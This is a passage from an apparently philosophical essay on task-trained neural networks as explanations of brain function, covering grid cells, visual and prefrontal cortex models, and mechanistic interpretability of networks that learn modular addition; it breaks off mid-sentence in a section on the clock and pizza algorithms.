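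The question that Schaeffer and colleagues raised also applies to the table. Dorrell and colleagues introduced the nonlinear objective because linear ones had failed to produce several modules. The nonlinear objective has some independent appeal, since an animal gains little from separating places it never confuses, and it also predicts the small angles physiologists have measured between the lattices of different modules. A peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* described two legitimate uses of such models. If the biological constraints are known, finding grids in the solution supports a hypothesis about their function. If experiments have already established the function, the model can help to identify the constraints. Adjusting both until grids appear tests neither. The experiments that disrupt grid cells in mice make the second use more defensible for path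 integration than it was for the proposed objectives of simple cells.

Other recent models leave out the contested place-cell targets but have some of the same problems. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) describes work in which networks must also preserve distances, so that equal steps across the floor produce equal changes in activity. All the units in one such model became grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington point out that this requirement applies only over a distance the modeller sets, and that it favours a particular wavelength much as the inhibitory surround did.

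*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a network to predict what an animal will sense next from its movements and from distorted versions of what it has just sensed. Both grid cells and place cells appear in the network, though under some settings place cells dominate. The training targets are sensory signals, so nobody has to specify place cells in advance. The model includes another biological constraint, that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory. Varying that constraint and the rest of the design as widely as Schaeffer and colleagues did would show how much the result depends on these choices.

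Even a network with the right task and pattern may work differently from the brain. The entorhinal cortex has cells that fire in a grid pattern only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, these cells shift the activity of the ordinary grid cells in the direction of travel, and recordings have found connections consistent with this. In the standard trained networks, units with striped maps do the path integration instead, and each group tracks movement along one direction. The grid units get their pattern from the striped units, and the network can keep track of position without the grid units.

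## Task-trained networks as models of visual and prefrontal cortex

Most of the networks that learned to track position never developed grid cells, so sharing a task with the brain was not enough to make them resemble it. Networks that recognise objects have resembled the brain more closely. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists found that units in networks trained to classify objects in pictures responded much like neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, although nobody had designed them to.

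Thompson recommends specifying, for every why-question, the range of systems the answer should cover. Here the range includes monkeys and networks, because the fact to be explained is a resemblance between them. Perhaps they are alike because they solve the same problem and there are few ways to solve it. If so, an objective that engineers chose for their own purposes could help explain why part of the brain responds as it does.

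### Predicting neurons from a network

Visual signals pass from V1, where simple cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Some IT cells respond to particular kinds of object, such as faces or chairs, even when the object's size, position or angle changes. The Gabor function describes V1 cells well, but nobody had found a comparable formula for V4 or IT.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, started from the task instead. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at nearly 6,000 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed eight kinds of computer-generated objects, including boats, chairs and faces, in widely varying positions, sizes and poses. The researchers picked the background scenes at random, so they gave no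 clue to the object.

Their networks were convolutional, which means that each layer applies the same small filters across the whole image and passes the results to the next layer. No unit in such a network corresponds in advance to a particular neuron. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for each recording site from a weighted sum of units,

$$\hat{y}(s) = \sum_k w_k\,u_k(s),$$

where $u_k(s)$ is the response of unit $k$ to image $s$. They chose the weights $w_k$ that best matched the site's responses to one set of images, then used the same weights to predict its responses to new images. Neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same stimulus, so the score counts only variation that is repeatable. If a prediction accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in a site's responses, and 72 per cent of that variation is repeatable, the score is 50 per cent. An area's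 score is the median over its sites.

Yamins and colleagues first tested thousands of small networks with one to three layers. They drew the filters at random and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each unit's receptive field. Among networks with random settings, accuracy at classifying objects correlated with the IT score at 0.55. When the researchers searched for settings that improved classification, the correlation rose to 0.78. The best classifiers predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT, which were worse at classifying objects.

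They then built a larger network with four layers, and chose its design by how well it classified a separate set of images, with different objects and backgrounds. They used neural data only to fit the final weights $w_k$. The top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the repeatable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted 51.7 per cent in V4, more than either the top or the bottom layer did. The V4 result is more surprising, because they had judged candidate networks only by their final answers.

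### What the controls rule out

A weighted sum of many units is flexible, so almost any rich description of an image might predict neurons fairly well. To check this, Yamins and colleagues tested several other models in the same way. These included the raw pixels, a standard computer-vision method, a bank of Gabor filters like those in V1, a model of V2, and HMAX, an earlier model of the whole pathway whose units have receptive fields about as large as those in IT. All of them predicted IT responses much less well than the network did.

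Yamins and colleagues also tested whether category information alone could explain the match, since IT cells respond to categories and any system that classifies correctly would then predict them. They used an *ideal observer*, an imaginary model that has the correct category of every image and no other information. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly less well than the network, and it predicted almost nothing in V4. The network must therefore share more with the cortex than correct categories. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the task and the layered architecture together produced the match, and that neither would have been enough alone.

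Later work supports a role for the task. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* had argued for one on philosophical grounds, whereas *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture but different training. In most of them, the layer that matched V4 was higher than the layer that matched V1, consistent with the order of these areas in the brain. In an untrained network, and in networks trained to solve jigsaws or find vanishing points, the same layer matched both areas. Different tasks also seem to suit different parts of the visual system. *STSBench* describes a comparison of models of the dorsal stream, a separate pathway that processes motion. The researchers who compared them concluded that this pathway is optimised for estimating the animal's own movement.

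Neuroscientists often report these scores as the percentage of variance that a model "explains". Thompson points out that this is a statistical term for how well one quantity predicts another. A score of 48.5 per cent does not mean that the network supplies half of an explanation of IT. An explanation also requires an argument about why the prediction works.

### How function limits form

Cao and Yamins argue that whether a task explains a network's features depends on how much good solutions to the task can differ. Each possible setting of the network's connections can be pictured as a point in a landscape, where height represents how well a network with those settings performs the task. If the landscape has one peak, or several close together, any system that performs well must have roughly the features found there, so the task explains those features. If it has many peaks far apart, the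 features of any one good system depend largely on where it started.

Cao and Yamins think object recognition is close to the first case, and their evidence is that networks predict neural responses without having learned from neural data. They compare this with the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick's model predicted a particular pattern of spots in X-ray photographs, and a molecule with a very different structure would probably have produced another pattern, so the successful prediction was good evidence for the model. Cao and Yamins accept that this reasoning works only when a prediction is hard to get right by luck, and they cite the failure of the control models as evidence that neural responses are hard to predict by luck. They add that the networks that predicted neurons best came from computer-vision researchers who wanted to win image-classification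 contests and knew little neuroscience.

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways evolution could have produced the brain's solution. A trained network should resemble the brain in only some of these scenarios.

| Scenario | Solutions that would work | What evolution produced | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One | That one | Yes |
| Convergent | Several, all similar | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
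| Contingent | Several, quite different | One of them, by historical accident | No |
| Multiple | Several, quite different | Different solutions in different lineages | No |

Biologists who study only living animals cannot easily tell the unique scenario from the contingent one, because they would observe a single solution in either case. Many species may share a structure because nothing else works, or because their common ancestor happened to have it. Training a network is another attempt at the same problem from a different starting point. If the network develops the same features, the contingent scenario becomes less likely.

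To say when this should happen, Cao and Yamins propose the contravariance principle, that harder tasks allow fewer solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Writing $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the sets of solutions, this means

$$S_A \subseteq S_B.$$

Their example of an easy task is telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, which many different networks could do. Far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories. They therefore advise neuroscientists against starting with the simplest version of a task, because it may have many solutions that are nothing like the brain's. Using a smaller network can also narrow the range of solutions.

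Cao and Yamins correctly call the principle a tautology, since adding requirements can never add solutions. But the solutions that remain need not be more similar to each other. Suppose every whole number from 0 to 10 is a solution to an easy task, and only 0 and 10 are solutions to a harder one. The number of solutions falls from eleven to two, while the average difference between two solutions rises from 4 to 10.

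The principle therefore cannot show by itself that a network and a brain will be alike. That conclusion also requires that the remaining solutions to object recognition be similar to one another, and that the network's task be close enough to the one that shaped the brain. Both are empirical hypotheses, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge, and they say the test is how accurate the predictions are.

### Better recognition, worse prediction

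If both bets were safe, networks should have kept getting closer to the brain as computer vision improved, but they did so only for some years. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from visual cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that IT scores on this benchmark rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy. At that point the best networks predicted about half of the variation in IT, and more accurate networks have predicted less of it.

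An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of what went wrong. The researchers tested 135 networks on recordings that show which parts of an image excite IT neurons. A network with 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3 per cent. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons responded strongly to the background. The recordings covered only 95 neurons, all in areas that specialise in faces, and 14 images for each monkey, but the researchers found the same decline in three other sets of recordings.

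The 2025 paper extends the comparison to hundreds of networks. About 30 per cent of them matched human accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT about as well as a small network from 2019. Better recognition and more training data went with better predictions of IT among the less accurate networks, but the researchers found no feature of design or training associated with better predictions among the more accurate ones. They think these more accurate networks classify photographs in ways that primates do not, such as by relying on background textures, or on watermarks and labels in the picture.

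Cao and Yamins had offered an explanation for this decline before it became clear. They expected systems with different tasks to reach different solutions, and noted that the databases used to train networks pose a task similar but not identical to the brain's. A network is marked correct on ImageNet if it recognises a fish by the hands of the angler holding it, but an animal needs to recognise a fish anywhere. The 2014 experiment had removed this kind of shortcut by using random backgrounds. On this view, raising the required score on ImageNet still shrinks the set of solutions, in line with the contravariance principle, but the solutions that remain can be less like the brain's.

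This answer keeps the principle but gives up the second bet. If every mismatch counted as proof that the brain's task is different, the approach would be as hard to refute as Kim found efficient coding to be. Its defenders need evidence about the brain's task that does not depend on whether the predictions succeed.

Linsley and colleagues tried changing what the networks learn from. In an online game, people had marked the parts of photographs that they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers trained six networks to classify images while also relying on the same parts. Leaving out a routine penalty on large weights, the loss is

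$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert P_i(g) - P_i(\phi) \big\rVert,$$

where $g$ is a map of the pixels that most affect the network's decision, $\phi$ is the map that people made, $P_i$ blurs both maps to scale $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match between them matters. The retrained networks predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others in all three sets of recordings. Because these gains came with familiar architectures, the researchers blame the earlier decline mainly on training methods and data.

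The experiment is good evidence that such networks can hold a more brain-like solution, but weaker evidence that a shared task leads them to it. The maps contain information about how people solve the problem, so the network no longer has to learn this from the task. A better test would change only the problem, for example by training networks on moving scenes like those an infant sees. Linsley, Feng and Serre propose this, and report that earlier small-scale attempts had mixed results.

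### Texture, layers and black boxes

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that a network can predict the brain's responses without processing images the way people do. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, since things shaped like cats usually have fur. A network that detects fur could therefore predict the responses of a neuron that responds to the shape of a cat. The prediction should fail for an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, which has the shape but not the fur.

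Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues reply in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that such findings count against particular networks as explanations of particular phenomena. The texture bias may show that a network does not explain how people categorise objects, but it does not disqualify deep neural networks (DNNs) in general. This is fair, but the bias is still a direct problem for the claim that a shared task explains the resemblance, because a network and a person who give an object the same name using different features have solved the task differently.

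Colaço, Craver and colleagues consider the question in their title ill-posed. Instead of answering it, they advise anyone who asks it to settle five matters first: what an explanation is, which phenomenon needs explaining, which features of the model do the explaining, how much of the explanation they provide, and what has to be intelligible to whom. A defender of trained networks can accept all this advice and still make a definite claim, such as that IT cells tolerate changes in an object's position because recognition requires it. The third matter is the most useful here, because settling it requires modellers to say which parts of a network they attribute to the brain. For example, they might attribute the order of the layers to the brain without supposing that monkeys learn from a million labelled photographs.

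Researchers also dispute whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the brain's visual areas. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love fed recorded brain activity into a network. Activity from early visual areas led to the right classifications only when it was fed into a high layer, whereas one would expect an early layer to work if early areas corresponded to early layers. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on scans of human visual areas V1 to V4 and found that networks can predict activity in these areas without arranging them in a hierarchy. Good predictions are therefore weaker evidence of a shared organisation than the comparison with DNA suggests.

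Critics also complain that using a network to explain the brain replaces one black box with another. In 2021 Chirimuuta argued that neuroscientists face a trade-off, because the models that predict best are the hardest to understand. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that a model can be hard to understand and still help people understand the phenomenon it represents. They distinguish two obstacles to understanding a network. Training a network does not show how it works, and its workings may be too complicated to grasp even when researchers look inside. Careful analysis can remove the first obstacle but not necessarily the second. The second is more serious for some networks than others, and it turned out to be quite small for a network trained on a simpler task than object recognition.

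### Choosing between motion and colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a display of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated which feature to judge, so the same display could require different answers. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which helps animals follow rules and ignore distractions.

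According to a common hypothesis, the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The recordings did not support this for motion in either monkey. Strong motion still changed prefrontal activity when only colour was relevant, and the change was larger than the one moderate motion produced when motion was relevant. Yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. Two other proposals hold that context changes either the pattern of activity that represents motion or the pattern that represents the choice. Mante and colleagues ruled these out too, because both patterns stayed nearly the same across contexts.

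To find an alternative, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a signal for the context, and had to output 1 or −1 depending on the relevant evidence. Its connections started out random, and training used no recordings from the monkeys. They then worked out how the trained network did the task by treating each unit's activity as one coordinate, so that the state of the whole network was a point in a space with many dimensions. In each context, the network had a line of points, called a *line attractor*, where its activity would stay constant without input. The state's position along the line represented the evidence so far, and the two ends were the two choices.

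A brief input pushes the network's activity off the line, and the activity then settles back onto it, usually at a different point. Close to the line, a simple formula gives the lasting effect of an input $u$:

$$\text{shift along the line} = \ell \cdot u.$$

Here $\ell$ is what Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*, scaled so that a push of one unit along the line produces a lasting shift of one unit. In two dimensions, let the line run along the first axis, and let motion push the activity by $(1, 1)$ and colour by $(1, -1)$. Both inputs initially move the activity one unit along the line. In the motion context, the selection vector is $(1, 1)$, so the lasting shift is $1 + 1 = 2$ for motion and $1 - 1 = 0$ for colour. As the network settles, it doubles the initial shift from motion and cancels the one from colour. In the colour context, the selection vector is $(1, -1)$ and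 the results are reversed. An input can therefore reach the network at full strength and still have no lasting effect on the activity's position along the line.

The network reproduced the main features of the prefrontal recordings, including the steady patterns for motion and choice. But in the monkeys, the signals for motion and colour faded before the dots disappeared, while in the network they lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain turns down these inputs once it has made a decision. The colour signals in one monkey were also ambiguous, and early filtering might explain them.

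This is a good example for Crook and Kästner because a trained network gave researchers a hypothesis they had not built in, with a mechanism simple enough to work through using pairs of numbers. But the match does not show that monkeys use this mechanism. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maneesh Sahani and colleagues reported that models with linear dynamics, fitted to prefrontal recordings from monkeys making this kind of decision, also captured the activity accurately.

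### Different solutions in different rats

The formula for the lasting shift suggests how other solutions could work. A context can suppress an input by changing the selection vector $\ell$, as in the trained network, or by changing the input $u$. Changing $u$ can alter how far the input pushes the activity along the line, or how far it pushes the activity in another direction, which matters once the activity settles. The table gives an example of each for the motion input.

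| What the context changes | Motion context: $\ell$, $u$, shift | Colour context: $\ell$, $u$, shift |
|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | $(1, 1)$, $(1, 1)$, 2 | $(1, -1)$, $(1, 1)$, 0 |
| Input along the line | $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$, 2 | $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, 0 |
| Input in another direction | $(1, 1)$, $(1, 1)$, 2 | $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, 0 |

In 2025 Pagan, Tang and colleagues, in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed mathematically that three dynamical solutions can support a computation that uses motion when it matters and ignores it when it doesn't. The final choices alone are not enough to tell the three apart. The team then trained rats on a new task in which evidence arrived in pulses at random but precisely known times, which let them measure how each pulse affected an individual rat's neurons and its decision.

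The rats all performed well, but they differed markedly in how they did it. The theory also predicted that a rat's behaviour would reflect the solution its brain used, and the data strongly supported this. The differences between rats are therefore unlikely to be noise in the recordings. *Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks* (Chang, 2025) begins to study how such differences develop during learning.

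The task and the mathematics explain the range of solutions available, but not why a particular rat's brain resembles a particular trained network, since another rat with the same task has a different solution. This loosely fits the contravariance principle, because choosing between two simple signals seems much less demanding than recognising any object from any angle. Strictly, though, the principle does not apply to this comparison, because neither task is harder by Cao and Yamins's definition. A system that recognises objects cannot necessarily weigh up pulses of evidence, so neither set of solutions contains the other.

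The differences between the rats also affect how closely a network should have to match a brain. In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins propose a revised 3M requirement, 3M++. Under it, a description must be detailed enough to run as a working model, and researchers should map a model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain to another's. If two rats use different mechanisms, it would be unreasonable to reject a network for differing from one of them as much as they differ from each other. But this variation also makes a match less informative, since a network that resembles only some rats cannot be a model of how rats in general make the decision.

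### Causes and histories

Chirimuuta had argued that some explanations by efficient coding are non-causal, and in 2018 also took up the dispute over whether dynamical models of the brain explain causally. By the test of intervention, most of the explanation that Mante and colleagues' network provides is causal. The network's coordinates represent the activity of cells, which an experimenter can change by stimulating them. The model predicts, for instance, that a brief push in the direction of the colour input should have little lasting effect while the monkey is judging motion. The selection vector depends on the strengths of connections, which can also change. The only part that no intervention could alter is the mathematical step from a given $\ell$ and $u$ to their product.

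That explanation concerns how a trained network makes a decision, whereas the claim that a shared task makes networks and brains alike concerns how they came to be as they are. Thompson distinguishes the two as constitutive and etiological explanation. A constitutive explanation of object recognition would describe a trained network's units and connections, and how they interact when an image arrives. Thompson reads the deep learning approach to neuroscience as mainly etiological, because it explains abilities by the architecture, objective and learning procedure that produced them. In this account, training prepares the network, and an image then triggers recognition.

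Thompson thinks this explains some of the resistance to the approach. Neuroscientists usually want to know how the parts of a brain produce a phenomenon, even when the phenomenon is learning, and an account of training does not provide that explanation. The reading also explains why a network can be useful even when many of its parts differ from the brain's, provided that a similar history shaped both.

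The etiological explanation is secure for a network, because engineers can retrain it with a different objective and see what changes, but for IT it rests on an assumption about the past. Yamins and colleagues describe IT as the product of evolution and development that selected for recognising objects, but nobody has a record of that selection, and monkeys did not learn to see from labelled photographs. The decline in Linsley and colleagues' comparisons makes the assumption harder to defend if the objective is accuracy on ImageNet, though the objective could still be something closer to what monkeys need from vision.

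Researchers can, however, observe the part of this history within a monkey's lifetime. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, report that optimising a layered model predicts how IT changes after a monkey trains on objects. Their result supports the etiological reading more directly than a match with an adult brain does, because the prediction tested was about what training changes.

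## A small network that learns modular addition

Neuroscientists can only guess which objective shaped the visual cortex, and they can record from only a small share of its cells. If we knew both the mechanism and the optimum of one system, we could ask what each explains. Networks that learn modular addition come close to being such a system. Researchers have worked out how several of them calculate their answers, and for one simple design they have proved what the best possible solution looks like.

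### Clock arithmetic and a late jump

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because we add clock hours modulo 12. In general, $(a+b) \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by the modulus $p$. If $p = 5$, then 3 and 4 add up to 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Each number entered the network as a *one-hot* code, a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. Nothing in this code indicates that 7 comes after 6. The network gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the highest-scoring one was its answer.

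The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and named them *grokking*.

### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by combining angles:

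1. It turns each input $a$ into $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$ for a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies. For each frequency, this places the numbers around a circle.
2. It multiplies the waves for $a$ by the waves for $b$. Identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ then give the cosine and sine for $a+b$.
3. It compares the result with every possible answer $c$ and adds up the frequencies, each with a weight $\alpha_k$:

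$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or $p$, so every cosine equals 1 and the waves peak together. For other answers, they partly cancel. The network needs no extra step to wrap around, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start.

This network relied on five of the 56 different frequencies for $p = 113$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell by four fifths. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

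This explanation is mechanistic by Kaplan and Craver's 3M standard. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley's $n$, $m$ and $h$, the frequencies correspond to identifiable parts. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 are each described well by a single frequency, and researchers can remove a frequency and observe the effect.

The mechanism also helps to explain the late jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only its five frequencies, and how well it did without them. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built up the waves, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The jump came as the network lost the memorised answers. The training included *weight decay*, which steadily pulls every connection strength towards zero, and the waves can produce the right answers with weaker connections than memorising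 takes. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this work as a case where studying a mechanism shows how a network learns an algorithm, as well as how the finished network runs it.

### What a second frequency adds

None of this explains why the network uses waves, when other methods could also get every answer right. A small example, with $p = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, suggests a reason. The right answer is 2, and there are only two frequencies. The table gives the score of each possible answer.

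| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |

The *margin* is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Frequency 1 alone gives a margin of 0.691, because 1 and 3 are next to the right answer, 2, on the circle and score 0.309. Frequency 2 puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 1 and 3 are far from 2. With half the weight on each frequency, the margin rises to 1.25.

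No other mixture does better. In every column the wrong answers average −0.25, so the right answer's average lead is always 1.25. The smallest lead cannot exceed the average, and it equals the average only if all the wrong answers tie, which happens only when the two frequencies have equal weight.

The same reasoning applies to larger primes, where the gain is much bigger. Giving all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies equal weight produces a margin of $p/(p-1)$. With $p = 113$, all 56 frequencies give a margin of 1.009, while a single frequency gives only 0.0015 because neighbouring numbers have almost the same angle.

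### Why the largest margin needs waves

The example assumed waves, but Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) did not in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. Their strategy set contains every setting of a network's weights, up to a fixed total size, and their objective is the smallest margin over all pairs of inputs. They proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ appears in at least one neuron.

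The proof applies to networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, where $p$ is a prime above 2. Each neuron adds its two input weights, squares the sum and multiplies it by an output weight, so its contribution to the score of $c$ is

$$(u_a + v_b)^2\,w_c.$$

Squaring produces the term $2u_av_b$, which supplies the product of waves that step 2 needs. Neurons with different phases cancel the unwanted terms.

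The size limit matters because a network could otherwise increase its margin simply by scaling up its weights. Morwani and colleagues measured size by the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \lVert\omega_i\rVert^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $\lVert\omega_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of neuron $i$'s squared weights. A neuron's output grows as the cube of its weights, so with this norm, doubling a neuron's output uses up twice as much of the limit. The neurons therefore share a fixed total of output, as the two frequencies did when each got half the weight.

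Each neuron should use a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies reduces its average lead over the wrong answers. Any list of weights is a sum of waves, and the lead depends on the product of three amplitudes at each frequency, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. The limit applies to the squares of these amplitudes. Suppose the product is 1 when a neuron uses one frequency. If the neuron splits its weights evenly between two, each amplitude falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of 0.71. Using different frequencies in different neurons, however, makes the wrong answers tie.

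Networks can get every pair right without such waves. Morwani and colleagues constructed one, but its margin is smaller. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds idealised networks from square waves as well as cosines and proves that they reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. Morwani's theorem does not cover these networks because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, but they also show that accuracy alone does not require smooth waves.

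An optimum explains a trained network only if training gets close to it. The usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the right answer's lead grows, even once every answer is right. When the leads are large, the loss from each pair shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{lead}}$, so a pair with a lead of 10 adds about 150 times as much as one with a lead of 15. Most of the loss therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest leads. If training also penalises large weights, the best use of weights of limited size is to make the smallest lead, called the margin, as large as possible. Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best solution's margin, relative to the size of its weights, approaches the maximum.

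Morwani and colleagues' theorem concerns the lowest point of the loss and does not guarantee that training will find it. But in their experiments, networks with squaring units and an $L_{2,3}$ penalty approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron used one frequency. ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights behaved similarly, though a typical neuron had only about 90 per cent of its power in one frequency.

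### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The theorem requires all 56 frequencies when $p = 113$, but Nanda and colleagues' network used five. With equal weights, those five give a margin of about 0.48, less than half the maximum. This does not contradict the theorem, because their transformer has a different architecture and they used a different penalty. But the network whose mechanism they worked out is not quite the one whose optimum Morwani and colleagues found.

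McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all the frequencies, while networks that learn their own code for the inputs, or have a second hidden layer, learn only a handful. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they counted in trained networks fit a logarithmic curve well. But they wrote that they did not know why the number of frequencies drops.

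One possible reason is the penalty on weights. In a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, doubling a frequency's contribution doubles its share of the penalty, so spreading the total over many frequencies adds no penalty. With another layer of learned weights, the contribution grows as the cube of the weights, while the penalty still grows as the square. Halving a frequency's contribution then reduces its penalty by only 37 per cent, and dividing a fixed penalty equally among $F$ frequencies divides the margin by $\sqrt{F}$. On this basis, the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have a margin of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for all 56. This rough calculation ignores the transformer's attention mechanism, but it shows how a few frequencies could be close to optimal under one norm and far from it under another.

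The number of frequencies a network uses also affects whether it fits a rival principle, *neural collapse*. In this pattern, a classifier's internal representations of its categories end up equally far apart, which for $p$ answers takes $p-1$ dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead arrange the answers in a circle, which takes only two. Each frequency adds two dimensions, so a network that uses only a few frequencies conflicts with the principle, though one that used all of them equally would fit it.

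### Which frequencies a network learns

No argument from the best margin could explain why Nanda and colleagues' network learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Relabelling every number $t$ as $2t \bmod 113$ leaves the task unchanged but turns these frequencies into 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. The two sets therefore have the same margin, and we need the network's history to explain why it learned one rather than the other.

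He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this history in networks with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. They trained mainly with the standard loss because, in their view, earlier theories had relied on approximations or non-standard losses, such as one with an $L_{2,3}$ penalty. Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies. They proved that the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output phases best aligned comes to dominate the neuron, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. This differs between neurons, so all 11 frequencies still appear in the network as a whole.

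The input code can also determine the order in which a network learns frequencies. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed networks that start with very small weights and have long plateaus between sudden drops in the loss. They replaced the one-hot code, which contains every frequency equally, with codes that contain some frequencies more strongly than others, and showed that the network learns the strongest frequency first. In one experiment the code combined frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. Other things being equal, halving a frequency's strength makes the minimum wait before the network learns it eight times as long.

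*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to sequences of any length and to any finite group, including those where the order of operations matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Two-layer networks again learn one component at a time, and the input code determines the order.

These results answer three different questions about the same network. The mechanism explains how the network gets 2 from 3 and 4, and what happens if someone removes a frequency. The margin explains why its neurons use waves, and what would change under a different limit on the weights. The starting weights explain which neuron uses which frequency. In Cao and Yamins's terms, the waves resemble a unique solution, while the particular frequencies resemble a contingent one.

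The margin explanation still depends on training having moved the network towards the optimum, much as Laughlin's explanation of the fly's eye seems to depend on selection. Whether that dependence makes the explanation causal may depend on whether one regards networks as mathematical objects, as the philosopher Stefan Buijsman does.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network that uses waves can combine them in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. They named Nanda and colleagues' method the *Clock* because it adds the angles of two points on a circle. The other method, the *Pizza*, takes their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the answer. It is called the *Pizza* because each answer has its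 own pair of opposite slices of the circle.

For a single frequency, the scores are

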